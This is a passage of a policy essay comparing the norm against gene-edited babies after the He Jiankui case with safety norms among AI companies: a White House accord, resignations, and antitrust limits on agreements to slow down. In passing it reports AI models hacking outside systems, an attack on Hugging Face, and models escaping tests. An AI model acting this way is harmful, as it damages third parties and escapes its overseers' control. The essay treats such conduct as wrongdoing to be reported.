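None of the 60 seems to have raised a public alarm. Suppose they had known for six months on average, and each had a 1% chance per month of speaking out. The chance that all would stay silent is 0.99^(60 × 6), or about 3%. So they were probably even less likely than that to speak out, or each was reassured by the others' silence. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that some defended their silence by saying they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who had tried to dissuade him, said people "weren't clear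 what to do".

Twin girls were born in October 2018. He Jiankui planned to announce the births in a scientific paper after the second summit, in Hong Kong that November. The day before the summit opened, the journalist Antonio Regalado revealed the project after finding descriptions of it that He Jiankui had posted in an official Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui then spoke at the summit while more than a million people watched online. One twin had the edit in only one copy of the gene and so would not be protected from HIV. Another woman was pregnant. When the bioethicist Alta Charo asked He Jiankui whether he understood the published principles, he replied that he had complied with all the criteria.

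More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling He Jiankui's experiment "crazy", and he lost his university post and the leadership of his company. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for illegal medical practice. The court also convicted two colleagues. By then a third edited baby had been born. Scientific American adds that all three men pleaded guilty and that the authorities found the team had falsified regulatory paperwork.

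China had guidelines against such experiments but no criminal law that exactly covered this one. It changed its criminal law in 2021 so that anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo faces up to seven years in prison. Its new civil code also requires research on human genes and embryos to obey the law and not endanger health or violate ethics.

### Did the norm fail?

Professional norms failed to prevent the births of gene-edited babies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) observed that a scientific consensus and regulations in much of the world opposed heritable editing, yet nothing stopped this experiment. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar and chaired the Hong Kong summit, called it a "failure of self-regulation".

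Benjamin Hurlbut, William's son and a critic of the Asilomar approach, blames the field's leaders as well as He Jiankui, and thinks the National Academies committee failed to set a clear enough limit. Richard Hynes, a member of the committee, answers that He Jiankui ignored its criteria and that it had also called for government regulation. Charo doubts that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui. That may be right, but a flat ban would have helped the people he confided in recognise a violation without judging whether the experiment met a list of vague conditions.

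The other reading is that the norm held. Nearly everyone condemned the experiment, and Baltimore and Lovell-Badge know of no later attempt. They are reluctant to credit the summit statements for this. They also acknowledge that nobody monitors the whole world, so a secret attempt may have gone unnoticed.

There has also been little reason to edit embryos. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually test several embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would help mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease, and a 2019 analysis that Undark cites estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. The threat of prison and the lack of demand may have deterred others as much as professional disapproval did.

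### New moratoria and new companies

In March 2019 several prominent scientists and ethicists, including the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, proposed a temporary global moratorium. It would have covered pregnancies but not laboratory research (Getz and Dellaire, *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, 2019). In May 2025 ISCT and two other gene-therapy organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium. They proposed enforcing it through stronger legal bans, denying funding and academic rewards to unauthorised work, and restricting access to equipment and materials (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*).

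That November, the three organisations repeated their position when news reports described companies trying to make heritable editing seem normal. Smith and Hunt (2026) renewed the call in August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions. Hunt runs the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include companies that develop gene therapies for patients. A scandal over edited babies could badly damage these companies' business, so their financial interests mostly favour following the norm.

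Professional norms don't restrain the new embryo-editing companies. Undark reports that the start-up Preventive has taken money from Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and has considered doing experiments abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. Max Berry, co-founder of another company, told a 2025 conference that with good funding, edited embryos could probably be implanted in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months. Berry thinks the real market is enhancement, such as taller or more intelligent children, though experts doubt that editing would do much for a trait as complex as intelligence.

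Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur and He Jiankui's ex-wife, has taken a more cautious position in public. Her company, Origin Genomics, announced in March 2026 that it would work only in the United States, do only research, and submit to independent ethics review. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported in September that the company was testing its technology. But the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* says Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to experimental treatments, as a way around the federal ban.

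Agreement among scientists may be weakening too. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes researchers who privately favour a more liberal approach but are mostly too timid to say so. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that new ways to reverse an edit undermine the traditional objection. The summit organisers always said that heritable editing was unacceptable "at this time", so this part of the norm was bound to weaken as the technique improved. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) describes a proposal by Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson to put enforceable international rules in place before that happens.

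### The White House accord

The most formal norm among American AI developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure the model does not break into other systems.
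2. **An internal check.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An outside check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **Board oversight.** A committee of independent directors receives reports from the people responsible for the other three layers and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

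The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. These arrangements are sensible, and the fourth layer could be useful. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Independent directors might have taken those warnings more seriously if they had received them.

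But the accord lacks the clear prohibition that makes the gene-editing norm easy to understand. Anyone who knows the facts can tell whether a doctor has implanted an edited embryo. A company could have all four layers and still pursue recursive self-improvement as fast as it liked. Amodei called the voluntary accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

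The government's separate scheme for vetting models before release is also voluntary. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the scheme is "voluntary" in name only and amounts to licensing without a law. If so, companies may be complying because they fear the president, which could work for a while but would depend on who was president and what they wanted. Because the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell when a company has broken them.

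### Letters and resignations

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They mainly asked a government to act, rather than asking colleagues to put off particular experiments, as biologists did in their 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. They may have done so because few of them could slow their own company and none could slow its competitors.

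Others have left, including the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported in *AISN #81* (2026) that public attention to AI risk surged afterward. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

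By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Robinson called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio then urged like-minded staff to follow.

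A resignation can embarrass a company and deprive it of a skilled employee. It also removes someone who might have objected to the next bad decision or told a regulator about it. If the people who worry most about safety all leave, an embedded evaluator will have fewer candid employees to interview. Bengio's advice therefore makes more sense before there is a regulator to talk to than after.

Outside researchers have tried public shaming. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which gathered over 1,000 signatures within a week. TNW reported that the organisers' reasons included Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics could do little except complain when the company removed a rule it had set for itself.

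### Why the gene-editing norm is easier to keep

Advanced AI promises far more profit than human gene editing. If a company could charge $1 million for each of a dozen edited births a year, it would earn $12 million. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The gap would narrow if genetic enhancement worked. About 96,000 American births in 2023 followed in vitro fertilisation. If a tenth of such parents paid $50,000 each, the market would be worth $480 million a year, and the norm against editing embryos has not yet been tested by that kind of incentive.

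Breaches of either norm can be hard to detect. Nobody can recognise an edited child by sight, and this case came to light largely because He Jiankui registered his trial and wanted scientific credit. A private clinic abroad that promised rich parents secrecy would have no such reason to reveal itself. AI companies often announce their new models, but they have commercial reasons to hide how they built them and what went wrong during testing. However, a large AI project involves many more people than a clinic does, and any of them might reveal a breach.

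AI researchers also disagree about what would count as wrongdoing. Most scientists who have issued statements on heritable editing agree that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo yet, even if they disagree about whether it will ever be right. Some AI researchers think training a more capable model is reckless, others think it is valuable, and some think it is both. They can more easily agree that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are wrong, but a norm against letting a model attack third parties gives little guidance on which models to build.

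Finally, biologists have more power to punish one another than AI developers do. A university scientist needs grants, a laboratory, journals that will publish the work, and sometimes a patent licence. He Jiankui's paper was still unpublished a year after the births, and MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) describes the dilemma it posed for journals. A frontier AI developer doesn't need its peers' approval if it has investors, customers and chips. Nvidia could refuse to supply a reckless developer, much as the Broad Institute refuses to license germline editing, but it would lose a valuable customer. Private money is now weakening peers' power over embryo editing too.

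### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

AI companies that try to strengthen their norms by acting together may also break the law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The subscribers claim, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), that the companies' leaders made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development.

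The claim looks weak if it rests only on public statements. American antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement, and people can say similar things without making one. Companies are also largely free to ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. A private promise by each company to delay its next model if the others did the same would be much riskier. Customers could argue that it deprived them of a better product, and successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

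Good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court held that a group can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could try to distinguish their case, for instance by limiting an agreement to a specific safety test, but a general pact to slow down would face much the same objection.

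Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. They may both be right, because companies can usually share information about a dangerous flaw or develop a common test without agreeing on when to release anything. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make it easier for the companies that signed the White House accord to hold the regular meetings they promised, but it probably wouldn't protect an agreement on the pace of development.

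Antitrust law poses little risk to a company acting alone, so Anthropic's 14-day wait is probably safe, but its competitors would risk violating that law by promising to match it.

### What norms can do for a regulator

Norms are most useful where a regulator depends on people's willingness to report problems. If staff see reporting a near miss as part of doing the job well, the regulator will hear about problems that no law has defined yet. Professional bodies could make this expectation explicit, as many engineers' codes of ethics already do for dangers to the public.

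The He Jiankui case suggests that this works much better when people know whom to tell. Porteus and Mello both objected, but only to He himself. If an international body or a Chinese regulator had invited confidential reports, and scientists had known they were expected to make them, one of the 60 might well have stopped the trial before the twins were born. An AI regulator could cheaply offer such a channel to outside researchers and contractors as well as employees, and protect those who used it.

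Norms can also make laws easier to pass. China was able to quickly make it a crime to implant edited embryos because hardly anyone defended the practice. Legislators working on AI may find it easiest to start with similar points of agreement, such as that developers must report when a model escapes from a test. The accord's external audits could likewise become a legal duty, with the results going to a regulator as well as to the board.

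A regulator can't tell from a professional norm whether a developer is following it, and a norm gives nobody the power to halt a training run. Norms also have the least influence on the people most likely to cause trouble. A secretive start-up, a foreign government or someone modifying an open-weight model may not care what the profession thinks, and a single failure may be enough to do the damage. Three children with edited genes had already been born by the time He Jiankui went to prison.
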